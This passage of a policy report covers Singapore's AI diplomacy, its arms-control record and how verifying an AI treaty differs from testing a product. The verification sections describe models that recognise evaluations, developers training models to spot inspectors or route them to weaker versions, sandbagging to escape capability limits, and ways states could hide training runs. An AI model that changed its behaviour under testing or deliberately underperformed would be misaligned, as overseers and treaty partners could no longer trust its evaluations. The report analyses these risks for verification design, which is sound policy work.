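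Balakrishnan suggested starting with scientific cooperation, comparable testing methods and quick reporting of serious incidents across borders. He cited the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue as foundations. After the speech he told Singaporean reporters that it was too early to say whether a convention was necessary, but that "at least the discussions have begun". His proposal is therefore better understood as an invitation to discuss a treaty than as a draft treaty.

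### The Finland–Norway declaration

Five days before the speech, Wong joined a declaration that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had organised. The text is in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It carries 22 signatures, including two from Finland and one from the European Commission, so 20 countries took part at first. The signatories make three requests:

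1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross capability thresholds.

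The signatories' text does not contain the word "binding", although The Straits Times reported that they had called for binding government oversight. It asks UN members only to "explore" an institution. The word "mandatory" is also weaker than it looks, because it appears in a request to companies about their own protocols. One company cannot make testing mandatory for its competitors, so a government would have to pass a law. Singapore has no such law, and Teo has been wary of one.

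The signatories also left the thresholds undefined (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). That was probably necessary to get 20 governments to sign within weeks of the incidents that alarmed them. But a threshold is useful only if somebody can measure whether a model has crossed it. Any government that wants a meeting when that happens needs a laboratory whose measurements the other governments trust.

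Half of the first 20 countries have fewer than ten million people. However, Singapore was the only one from South-east Asia, and none came from Latin America, the Caribbean or the Pacific islands, where many of the Forum's members are. This shows that Forum members do not automatically support Singapore's position on AI. Many have more urgent concerns, such as debt and rising seas, and may see frontier AI as a problem for other countries. Finland and Norway led the effort, though, so the list does not show that Singapore asked its usual partners and failed to persuade them.

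The United States, China and Britain were not among the signatories. Stubb preferred a body like the IAEA within the UN, but he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because it involved the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian report of an interview with Politico. Støre hoped that the G7 and the G20, smaller groups of large economies, would take up the subject. Those groups would be better places to reach the governments that host frontier developers, but worse for Singapore, which belongs to neither and attends the G20 only as a guest.

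### Reactions and what followed

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the declaration. Turkey's foreign minister had signed it, and its president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, used his UN speech to call for a common legal framework for AI. By 28 October leaders of another 11 countries, including France, Switzerland and Sierra Leone, had endorsed the declaration, bringing the total to 31 countries plus the European Commission.

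The clearest American comment on the general approach came from Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director. He told a conference in Singapore on 13 October that the new reality of cybersecurity "cannot be turned over to the international institutions", according to The Straits Times. He was talking about cybersecurity, not AI treaties, and was not answering Balakrishnan. But frontier models' ability to find and exploit software flaws was a main reason for the declaration, so his objection would very likely apply to the proposed institution.

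On the same day, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, asked for almost the opposite. He wanted minimum standards for AI testing, similar to accounting standards, and certified independent auditors. He added that information sharing could not rest on "ad hoc arrangements". Singapore's scheme for accrediting private testers, which began the next day, fits his request for auditors fairly well, although it does not cover frontier models.

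Stubb and Støre held a follow-up meeting online on 28 October, with 22 countries and the European Commission. Wong was more cautious there than Balakrishnan had been in New York. He suggested that interested countries form small, voluntary groups to work on particular problems, and said they should not try to establish an "elaborate new international architecture" from the outset, though just over two weeks earlier he had called for an independent global watchdog.

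These positions are compatible if the pilot is meant to come first and the institution later, and Wong described the pilot as a way to build confidence before considering a wider framework. The risk of this order is that countries may decide they have done enough once they have a harmless voluntary scheme. The piracy centre has shared reports for two decades without becoming anything stronger, although nobody intended it to become stronger. Finland and Norway said experts would continue the talks but set no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).

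Other hosts soon took up the subject. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026), a newsletter article about the Paris declaration, reports that on 9 November Finland joined other governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies in pledging to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings of serious incidents. The companies' participation matters because they control access to the models.

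Two weeks later the UN and Barbados, a country with fewer than 300,000 people, co-hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres called there for an international framework to manage AI risks, with credible, independent oversight, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). He also wanted countries to have comparable assessments, common terms and the capacity to test AI in their own local contexts. These are close to Singapore's own aims. Many small, neutral countries could host talks on AI, so being one does little to set Singapore apart.

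Singapore will have another chance to convene governments when it chairs ASEAN in 2027. Balakrishnan said that foreign leaders come to ASEAN's meetings because there is business to be done, and both the United States and China normally send senior ministers. The chair helps set the agenda, so Singapore could propose an incident-reporting pilot to its neighbours first and then offer it to the visiting governments. It would have to persuade the neighbours, none of whom signed the September declaration when it opened.

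## How has Singapore behaved inside arms-control regimes?

Singapore has joined every major treaty against weapons of mass destruction except the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no inspectorate has accused it of breaking one. But it has never had such weapons, so most of these commitments require little sacrifice. Checking cargo at its port for weapons parts is harder because it can slow the trade the country depends on, and Singapore's record there is more mixed.

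### The treaties it has joined

The years below come from Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Singapore*, a profile by a project that urges states to join the ban treaty.

| Agreement | Year for Singapore | How others check |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Ratified 1975 | No inspectors |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Ratified 1976 | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors |
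| Safeguards agreement with the IAEA | In force 1977 | The IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Ratified 1997 | Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) |
| Southeast Asia Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone | Ratified 1997 | IAEA safeguards |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Ratified 2001 | Monitoring stations around the world, though the treaty is not yet in force |
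| Additional Protocol with the IAEA | In force 2008 | Inspectors can visit more places at short notice |

The Additional Protocol is the most intrusive nuclear agreement on the list. The IAEA approved the model text in 1997, after failing to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. It lets inspectors visit sites where a state has not declared any nuclear material, often at a day's notice. Singapore brought its own protocol into force 11 years after the model text was approved.

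In practice the IAEA has little to inspect, because Singapore has no nuclear facilities. Singapore also has a "small quantities protocol", which spares states with very little nuclear material most routine reporting and inspection. In July 2025 it launched a nuclear research and safety institute to help it study whether to use nuclear power. If it decided to build a reactor, it would lose the protocol, and the IAEA would regularly inspect the plant.

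Chemical inspections are a better test because Singapore has a large petrochemical industry. OPCW inspectors can visit commercial plants that have never made a weapon to check their owners' declarations. In 2000 Singapore passed a law that requires companies to declare certain chemicals and admit the inspectors. One of Singapore's laboratories also analyses samples for the OPCW. A chemical company that lets foreign officials examine its equipment and records risks exposing its trade secrets, much as an AI developer would.

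The United States rejected a proposed method of verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention partly because it might expose proprietary information, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of what arms-control agreements can teach AI negotiators. The Soviet Union secretly violated the convention until defectors exposed it. Because the convention has no verification system, other members have to take Singapore's word that it complies, as they do with every member.

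### Why it abstained on the nuclear ban

On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained, according to the United Nations' *Conference to Negotiate Legally Binding Instrument Banning Nuclear Weapons Adopts Treaty*. Singapore had voted to start the negotiations and taken part in them.

Singapore's delegate said the new treaty's final text left out a proposal about the South-east Asian nuclear-weapon-free zone and kept a phrase Singapore had wanted to delete about other agreements. He wanted the treaty not to affect states' rights and obligations under existing ones, particularly the NPT and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. He also thought the negotiators needed more time and should have worked harder to avoid legal uncertainty.

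Article 18 of the 2017 nuclear ban treaty protects a member's obligations under older agreements only where they are "consistent with" the ban. Singapore called this wording ambiguous. Stuart Maslen, a law professor, disagreed in an article republished by DIPublico as *The Relationship of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. He argued that the clause simply stops a state from using a weaker treaty as an excuse to do what the ban forbids.

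Maslen's reading is convincing on obligations, but Singapore was also worried about rights. An early draft protected states' "rights and obligations" under the NPT, but the final clause mentions only obligations. The law of the sea gives warships a right to pass through international straits, and several delegations had wanted the ban to cover the transit of nuclear weapons. Singapore lies beside one of the world's busiest straits and regularly hosts American warships, so it had good reason to want certainty about passage rights. The link to warships is an inference, because Singapore's delegate did not mention them.

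Singapore's other concern was that the nuclear powers were absent. In October 2017 it told a UN committee that meaningful progress on disarmament would be possible only when "all relevant parties" joined the effort (*Statement by Mr John Khoo, First Secretary, Permanent Mission of Singapore*). Singapore has since observed all three meetings of the treaty's members, but it is the only ASEAN country that has not signed. In November 2025 it told the UN again that its concerns "were not fully addressed" (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Singapore's Explanation of Vote After the Vote on A/C.1/80/L.55*, 2025).

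The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor argues that Singapore already complies with every prohibition in the nuclear ban treaty and could join without changing its conduct. If so, Singapore abstained to avoid legal risk and probably friction with the nuclear powers, not to stay free to do something the treaty prohibits. Supporters of an AI convention should expect similar caution. Although Singapore proposed the idea, it may not sign a text that most small states support if the United States and China stay out or if the wording conflicts with its other agreements.

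### Its position in 2026

Burhan Gafoor, who had chaired the UN's cyber security talks, set out Singapore's current position at the NPT Review Conference in New York on 28 April 2026 (*Statement by Ambassador Burhan Gafoor, Permanent Representative of the Republic of Singapore*, 2026). He called the NPT the cornerstone of efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but said it was under unprecedented strain. He asked the nuclear powers for verifiable reductions, and every NPT member without an Additional Protocol to adopt one. He also wanted early talks on a verifiable ban on producing material for bombs.

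Gafoor held Iran to its safeguards obligations despite the war in the Persian Gulf, and urged North Korea to return to the treaty. He named no country when he criticised the large powers' growing arsenals and regretted statements by "public officials" that could undermine the test ban. Such caution is normal in diplomacy, but a testing body would sometimes have to publish a bad result about a named American or Chinese model. Singapore has sometimes been blunter. In 2022 it condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine and imposed its own sanctions and export controls, although the Security Council had not required any.

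Singapore is also still trying to get the nuclear powers to sign the protocol to South-east Asia's nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty, in which they would promise not to use nuclear weapons in the zone. None has signed it. In October 2025, *Statement by Brandon Lim, First Secretary at the General Debate* said Singapore would keep exploring whether powers that accept the protocol without reservations could sign before the others. China has long said it is ready to sign. An AI agreement could also let willing countries sign first, but a developer in one of them might object to accepting limits before its rivals.

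### The Proliferation Security Initiative

In December 2002 Spanish forces boarded a ship off Yemen and found North Korean missiles under its cargo of cement. The United States let the ship go because it had no legal authority to seize the missiles, which Yemen had bought. In May 2003 President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), in which states promise to help one another stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related materials.

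The PSI is a set of promises, not a treaty, and it has no secretariat. The Congressional Research Service (2005) reported that the PSI also had no established funding and no database of successes and failures in its early years, and that many people saw this informality as an advantage. States can join quickly and decide case by case what to do. But without a public record of results, outsiders can't easily judge how much the PSI has achieved.

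Suppose Australia suspects that a container bound for Singapore holds parts for making bomb-grade uranium. Under the principles of the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI, 2018), Australia would quickly pass the information to Singapore, which would protect anything classified in it. Once the ship reached port, Singapore could search it and seize the parts under its own law. If the ship were still on the high seas, only the country whose flag it flew could normally search it or let another country do so. PSI members promise only to "seriously consider" giving that consent. If a country outside the group refused, the PSI would give nobody any new power to board, because it relies on existing law.

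Singapore joined the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) early, though sources differ on when. Its own slides, *Singapore's Participation in the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (ASEAN Regional Forum, 2019), date its membership of the PSI's group of operational experts to 2003. Boese (Arms Control Association) reports that Bush named it as a new participant on 11 February 2004, while the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reported that it joined at a meeting on 4 March. Singapore probably took part in the expert work before it joined formally. Its navy had already practised boarding ships with the Americans and others in January 2004.

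Singapore has since hosted four exercises, all called Deep Sabre.

| Date | Who took part | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2005 | 12 partner countries, with ten ships and six patrol aircraft | Held the first PSI exercise in South-east Asia |
| October 2009 | 18 partner countries | Held the second Deep Sabre |
| September 2016 | More than 800 people from 21 countries | Stormed a mock suspect ship, inspected containers and discussed scenarios |
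| October 2021 | 130 people, with 22 other countries online | Planned how to stop a shipment of controlled substances |

Teo Chee Hean, then defence minister, gave the figures for 2005 and 2009 in his opening speeches, *Effective Multinational Cooperation to Counter Proliferation* (2005) and *Opening Address by Deputy Prime Minister and Minister for Defence* (2009). Singapore also took part in Japan's PSI exercise in December 2025.

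The 2016 discussions were at least as useful as the ship-storming. Participants said that trade interests, limited resources and legal liability affected whether a country would act on a warning. A government that received a tip about a dangerous AI model would face similar pressures, especially if the model belonged to a large investor.

### Why China stayed out

China officially objects to the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) on legal grounds. In 2005 Zhang Yan, then head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, said China shared the PSI's aims, but that the PSI had not completely ruled out interdictions that went beyond international law. UPI's *China Won't Sign On To PSI* (2005) reported his remarks, and also reported that China had to consider the feelings of North Korea, an obvious target of the searches. The ministry has more generally endorsed universal agreements, negotiated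 among many states, as the best way to deal with proliferation.

The legal objection has weakened over time. The PSI's principles call for members to stay within international law, and *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) and Interdiction at Sea* (Su 2012), an article offering a Chinese perspective, found that PSI operations had been largely lawful. China still did not join, which suggests that its concern was also political. The United States created the group and chose its first partners, so Beijing can easily see it as an American coalition for searching ships, whatever its legal basis.

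China had declined to join the Proliferation Security Initiative, but it attended the 2021 exercise in Singapore online, according to the Singapore Ministry of Defence's *Singapore Hosts Fourth Proliferation Security Initiative Exercise* (2021). Attending committed China to nothing, because the meeting dealt with best practice and an imaginary shipment. China's participation is still a small point in Singapore's favour as a host.

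### Policing the port

Singapore needed a law for stopping suspect goods to make its PSI membership meaningful. In *National Statement* (2016), Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong acknowledged that illicit nuclear material could pass through the country's port. The main law, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, took effect in January 2003, more than a year before the UN Security Council required every state to control such exports. Singapore had commercial reasons to act early. A port with a reputation for smuggling could face slower checks abroad, and the country was completing a free trade agreement with the United States.

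Singapore Customs administers the Act. A company needs a permit to export anything on a list of military and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The list follows those of the main international export-control groups, although Singapore belongs to none of them. Emailing a controlled design abroad counts as an export. The Act also covers brokers who arrange deals between other countries.

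Cargo that only changes ships in Singapore faces lighter rules, and the trader needs a permit only for the more sensitive items on the list. However, a "catch-all" rule applies to any goods, listed or not, if the trader knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone will use them for weapons of mass destruction. A first offence can lead to two years in prison and a fine of S$100,000 or three times the value of the goods, whichever is greater.

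Singapore handles the equivalent of more than 40 million standard containers a year, or over 100,000 a day, and most of them are only changing ships. Opening 1% would mean more than 1,000 searches a day, so customs officers have to rely on cargo documents, intelligence and companies' own checks. Singapore gives companies with good internal controls simpler permits, which lets officers concentrate on the rest. But a smuggler can write a false description or destination on the documents.

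### Where enforcement fell short

In 2007 and 2008 a Singaporean businessman, Lim Yong Nam, helped send 6,000 American radio modules to Iran through Singapore, after telling the American authorities that Singapore was the final destination. American forces later found 16 of them in roadside bombs in Iraq. Singapore did not extradite him. Indonesia arrested him in 2014 and sent him to the United States, where he pleaded guilty. The modules were ordinary commercial parts, which can easily be left off a control list.

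Another case showed that Singapore's law fell short of its purpose. In 2013 Panama stopped a North Korean ship that was carrying Cuban weapons under sacks of sugar. Chinpo Shipping, a Singapore company, had paid for the ship's passage through the Panama Canal. A court convicted it of breaking Singapore's sanctions rules and transferring money without a licence. In 2017 the High Court overturned the sanctions conviction because prosecutors had not proved that the payment could have contributed to North Korea's nuclear programme. The rule they had used concerned nuclear and similar programmes, but the weapons were conventional.

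Controls on AI chips have raised similar problems. In February 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud, rather than with breaking the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips.

These cases show that passing a law is only a first step, but not that Singapore ignores smuggling, since it prosecuted Chinpo and lost part of the case on the law. Gafoor told the 2026 conference that Singapore maintains a "robust" export-control regime and fully implements all Security Council resolutions. A better test of the regime would be how many suspect shipments it stops and how many it misses, though nobody can know how many it misses.

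### What an AI agreement could use

Singapore prefers voluntary rules for AI but seems willing to use binding ones for arms control. Its laws on chemical weapons and strategic goods set out which companies must act, what they must declare and what happens if they don't. If an AI treaty required states to license exports of a dangerous model's parameters, Singapore could adapt its strategic goods law, which already covers designs sent by email.

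But Singapore has no frontier developer, so it could accept inspections of frontier models as easily as it renounced nuclear weapons. Data centres would be a harder test, because Singapore has more than 70 and foreign cloud companies run many of them. An agreement that let inspectors see who was training models there could worry those companies and reduce investment in Singapore. Accepting that risk would be better evidence of commitment than signing a treaty on frontier models.

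Singapore's work with the IAEA also suggests a way to attract other countries to an AI agreement. Wasil and colleagues found that the IAEA and the OPCW encourage states to take part by helping them with peaceful uses of nuclear technology and chemistry. Singapore supports this work by joining the IAEA in training officials from developing countries, and in July 2025 it renewed the programme for five years. It could offer similar courses in AI testing, so that poorer members would also gain skills from joining.

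Singapore has already brought some of this diplomacy to AI. It belongs to the core group behind a UN resolution on military AI proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea, and it favours a global consensus on the subject. In December 2025 it also became a founding signatory of Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains. The PSI shows the difficulty of pursuing global consensus while joining American-led coalitions. An informal coalition can start quickly and hold joint exercises for two decades, but if the United States starts it, China may never be more than an occasional guest.

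## How does verifying a treaty differ from testing a product?

A product test examines an AI system that its maker has agreed to hand over, while treaty verification has to cover a whole country, whose government may hand over only the models it is willing to show. Singapore built its AI testing tools for products. Inspectors could use some of them to verify a treaty, but none would find a model that a government had kept secret.

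### When the other side may cheat

The table compares a test of a bank's chatbot with a check on a state that has promised to limit its AI training.

| | Bank's chatbot | State's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks for the check | The bank, or a customer who wants reassurance | The other governments in the agreement |
| What the tested party wants | To find faults, or at least to pass | To prove that it is complying, or to hide that it is not |
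| What the testers examine | One version of one product | Every relevant model, training run and data centre |
| Who sees the evidence | The bank, which can keep the report private | Inspectors, who must then convince rival governments |
| What follows a failure | Repairs or a delayed launch | Diplomatic pressure, sanctions or the end of the agreement |

The main difference between verifying a treaty and testing a product is the motive to cheat. A bank that fudges the test of its own chatbot will usually suffer when its customers run into the faults. A government that secretly trains a forbidden model, however, may gain a military or commercial advantage for as long as nobody notices. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) therefore assume that the state is trying to hide the breach, and they describe a way to evade each method they propose.

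Companies can cheat on product tests, just as states can cheat on treaties. In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. But a regulator can buy the same car from a dealer and measure its exhaust on the road, while a treaty inspector cannot buy an AI model that is kept secret.

Inspectors must also protect the secrets of the country they inspect. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, suggests that a checking scheme might be reasonable for road traffic figures but impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. A model's parameters are more like the formula, because anyone who copies them has the model.

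Nuclear inspectors have sometimes avoided this problem by taking physical measurements. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts developed equipment that distinguished the two missiles by the neutrons their warheads gave off, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Nobody has a comparable instrument for measuring how dangerous an AI model is.

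A failed treaty inspection leads to a political dispute. The IAEA cannot punish a state, so it reports violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear work in Iran. The IAEA then inspected and found violations, and years of sanctions and talks led to a deal in 2015. The United States left the deal in 2018, as Wasil and colleagues recount in their separate study of security agreements.

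A bank can also end a product test without anyone suspecting that it has something to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a treaty could count a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself. Such a rule works only while both sides want to keep the treaty. Russia stopped inspections under New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in August 2022. The United States accused it of non-compliance in January 2023, and Russia suspended its participation a month later.

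### Four things an inspector has to establish

Baker and colleagues wrote their paper for RAND, an American research organisation, which has not yet had it formally peer reviewed. Under their scheme, a state would first declare its large computing clusters and what it uses them for. Inspectors would then check four things:

1. The state trained and used its declared models in the way it says.
2. Those models obey the agreed rules.
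3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale AI work.
4. The state has no hidden data centres or large, scattered collections of chips.

Testing a model helps only with the second item, but a government that wants to cheat will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would detect 90% of forbidden models on the declared list but only 20% of hidden data centres, the government will hide a data centre, and better model tests will not raise the 20% detection rate.

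### The twentieth training run

If a state carried out 20 large training runs and declared only 19, inspectors could test all 19 models and pass every one without learning anything about the twentieth. A cheating government would declare the models it expected to pass.

The inspectors could instead look for the missing run. Suppose it could have taken place at any of the state's 20 known data centres, and the inspectors can visit five, chosen at random. If they visit the right one, they have an 80% chance of noticing the run, because the state may have wiped the records. Their chance of finding it is therefore 5/20 × 0.8 = 20%.

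| Change to the example | Calculation | Chance of finding the run |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors never miss the run at the right site | 5/20 × 1 | 25% |
| They visit ten sites | 10/20 × 0.8 | 40% |
| Intelligence reports narrow the search to eight sites | 5/8 × 0.8 | 50% |
| A whistleblower names the site | 1 × 0.8 | 80% |
| The run took place at a twenty-first site that nobody knows about | 0 × 0.8 | 0% |

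Inspecting each site better helps much less than knowing which sites to inspect. Repeating the five random visits every year would raise the chance of detection to about 49% after three years, if the evidence survived that long, but by then the government would have had the model for three years.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

Even for a declared model, inspectors need to know that they tested the right one, because a state could hand over a harmless version and use another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes running the model in a protected part of the chip, both during the test and in everyday use, and confirming that the code and parameters are the same each time. One way to compare them is with a digital fingerprint, a short string calculated from the whole model that changes if anyone alters a single parameter.

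The same protection could allow the double-blind tests that the Singapore Consensus favours. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential testing with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a determined government, and Baker and colleagues also expect that attackers could break current versions.

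A fingerprint would show that a model had changed since the test, but not whether the change mattered. Developers update their models often, so a treaty would have to say which updates require a new test, perhaps any that involve more than a set amount of extra training. Even that rule could miss important changes, because a little retraining can undo a lot of safety work. Bengio and colleagues report that the best methods for removing dangerous knowledge from open models withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. Inspectors who monitor projects involving thousands of chips could easily miss retraining on such a small scale.

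### Models that notice the test

Some models can now recognise that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. When Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, evaluated Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model often mentioned that it might be in a test. According to Bengio and colleagues, Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned with its developer's intentions. Agents in the joint exercise that Singapore's institute helped to lead also noticed that some tasks were simulations.

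In a product test, the developer and the tester normally both want to keep the model from noticing that it is being tested. Under a treaty, the developer may want the model to notice. It could train the model to recognise the inspectors' style of question, or detect their network address and send them to a weaker model. If an agreement restricted any model that scored above a certain level on a test of cyberattacks, a model could escape the restriction by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

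Bengio and colleagues suggest removing clues that could tell a model it is being tested, and watching for suspicious behaviour during the test. Inspectors would find it difficult to remove the clues, since a foreign team's questions about nerve agents look unlike ordinary use. They might learn more from records of real use. Under Baker and colleagues' scheme, states would declare a model's inputs and outputs as well as the model itself, so inspectors could see how it behaved when nobody was testing it. These records would not reveal an ability that nobody had used yet, and the state might falsify them.

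### Ways to find what a state has not declared

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight sets of proposals for checking AI agreements and found that most of the measures were slight variations on the same ideas.

| Mechanism | What it could show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and site inspections | Whether the chips at a site match the state's list | Usable now, if the state lets inspectors in |
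| Tracking chips from the factory | Where new chips go | Feasible for new chips, but many existing ones have no known location |
| Devices in or beside the chips | Whether the chips do only the declared work | Needs years of research to resist a hostile state |
| Training records that inspectors can partly re-run | Whether a run happened as the state says | Needs more research and a data centre that both sides trust |
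| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any breach that staff know about | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| Satellites, spies, and power, customs and financial data | Large hidden sites and unusual purchases | Governments already use these for other purposes; weak against small sites |

Inspectors could start with simple methods such as counting chips, checking their serial numbers and installing cameras. Establishing what the chips have been used for is much harder. One way is to take the total computing a data centre could have done and subtract the work inspectors can confirm. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 95% of them, 360,000 remain unexplained. That is too few for a forbidden run that needs 3 million chip-hours, but nine such sites working together could complete it in a month.

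Scher and Thiergart are concerned about this kind of distributed training, in which groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could each contribute to one large run. In November 2024 they wrote that engineers could probably design and test one type of secure monitoring processor that could be added to existing chips in less than two years. In July 2026 Bengio and colleagues still described designing and installing such hardware as future work. Researchers are making progress on parts of the problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a way to collect raw evidence of a cluster's activity, but it does not address clusters that a state has not declared.

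New AI chips are easier to track than existing ones because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced AI chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that 20.2 million frontier AI chips already exist, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to a company. Some of the remaining 4.5 million belong to smaller known firms, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner.

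Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts of power, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Some proposed treaties would restrict much smaller sites. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to ban any group of more than 16 such chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk, and their draft is stricter than most governments would probably accept. But even a limit 100 times higher would leave many forbidden sites too small for satellites to identify. Larger sites can also be hidden, for example by building them underground and pumping their heat into a lake.

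People may notice treaty violations that satellites miss. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and three people who exposed wrongdoing at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. A researcher in an authoritarian country would find it harder to collect a reward or even contact an inspector. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular interviews with staff, so that talking to inspectors does not in itself make someone look like an informer. How well this works would depend on how many people knew about a breach and how loyal they were.

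Governments could practise some of these methods before they agree on any treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes trying them on American export controls, where officials already want to know who has the chips. Checking whether a buyer's stated purpose fits its business is fairly established, but auditing how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer would be new.

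### Which questions Singapore's tools answer

Singapore has several tools for examining a declared model and almost none for finding an undeclared one.

| Question | Singapore's nearest tool | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model meet the requirement? | The starter kits, Moonshot, accredited testers and the Singapore AISI's joint tests | Useful for ordinary product risks; little experience of dangerous capabilities |
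| Is the tested model the one in use? | Tests of live applications | The tester sees the application that the company connects, with no proof that customers get the same one |
| Has the model changed since? | IMDA's advice to monitor and retest | The company does the checking |
| Did the model behave differently because of the test? | Research by the Singapore AISI and the Singapore Consensus | Researchers have recorded cases but have no reliable remedy |
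| Has the state declared every training run? | None | |
| Are there hidden chips or data centres? | Controls on strategic goods | Customs may notice a suspicious shipment through Singapore, but not where the chips end up |

IMDA designed its tools for companies that come forward voluntarily, so these gaps are not a criticism of the agency. Although self-assessment is a sensible way to help an honest bank, it is useless for checking a dishonest government. The testing standard that Singapore has proposed at ISO would not show that a state had submitted every model, either.

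Customs work is the closest Singapore comes to treaty verification, because customs officers already have to allow for shippers who lie. The government could build on this by requiring data centres in Singapore to declare their AI chips and letting outsiders check the declarations. It would learn how to run such a system without access to anyone's model, although it could run one only in its own territory.

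### Where model tests would still matter

Some agreements would hardly need model tests. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Inspectors would enforce these limits by counting chips and checking how the chips are used, so they would not need to know what a model could do.

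Other agreements would depend on tests. For example, states might agree that nobody may release a powerful model until testers have measured how much it would help someone build a biological weapon. Baker and colleagues give a similar example, in which a developer whose model failed would have to reduce the risk and pass further tests before releasing it widely. An agreement based on the Finland–Norway declaration would also need such tests.

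A rule about public release would also make hidden models less of a problem, because a company cannot sell a model to the public in secret. If the agreement included a list of models that had passed, a rival government or a journalist could notice an unlisted model on sale. Inspectors would still need to check that the company was selling the version they had tested, and they would miss models that a company or an army used only internally.

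Tests could also help set limits on computing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and better methods let developers get more out of the same amount of computing each year. An international body could regularly test models trained just below the limit to see when to lower it.

The thresholds would need a safety margin, because a model may be capable of worse behaviour than testers find. If a model stops at step 10 of a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps, like one that the UK institute uses, it may have reached its limit. But the testers may have given it poor instructions, or it may be deliberately underperforming. Governments that wanted to prevent the full attack would therefore do better to require safeguards at, say, step 16 than to wait until a model completes all 32.

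## Could AI testing copy the laboratory networks for chemical and nuclear inspection?

AI inspectors could copy most of the procedures that chemical and nuclear inspectors use, but their results would be much less certain. Both inspectorates send samples to national laboratories, some in countries that distrust one another, and check the laboratories' work instead of relying on their honesty. An agreement that depended on testing declared AI models would need a similar system, because few governments would accept the findings of a single foreign institute.

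### How a laboratory becomes designated

The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, has its own laboratory in the Netherlands, but it sends samples from investigations to outside laboratories that it has designated. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, any laboratory in a member state can try to qualify. It needs accreditation for analysing chemical warfare agents, usually under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, and then has to pass the OPCW's practical proficiency tests.

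For each exam, a volunteer laboratory prepares samples and adds weapons-related chemicals without telling the participants which ones. Another volunteer helps the OPCW evaluate the answers. Participants get six samples and 15 days to analyze them, according to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*.

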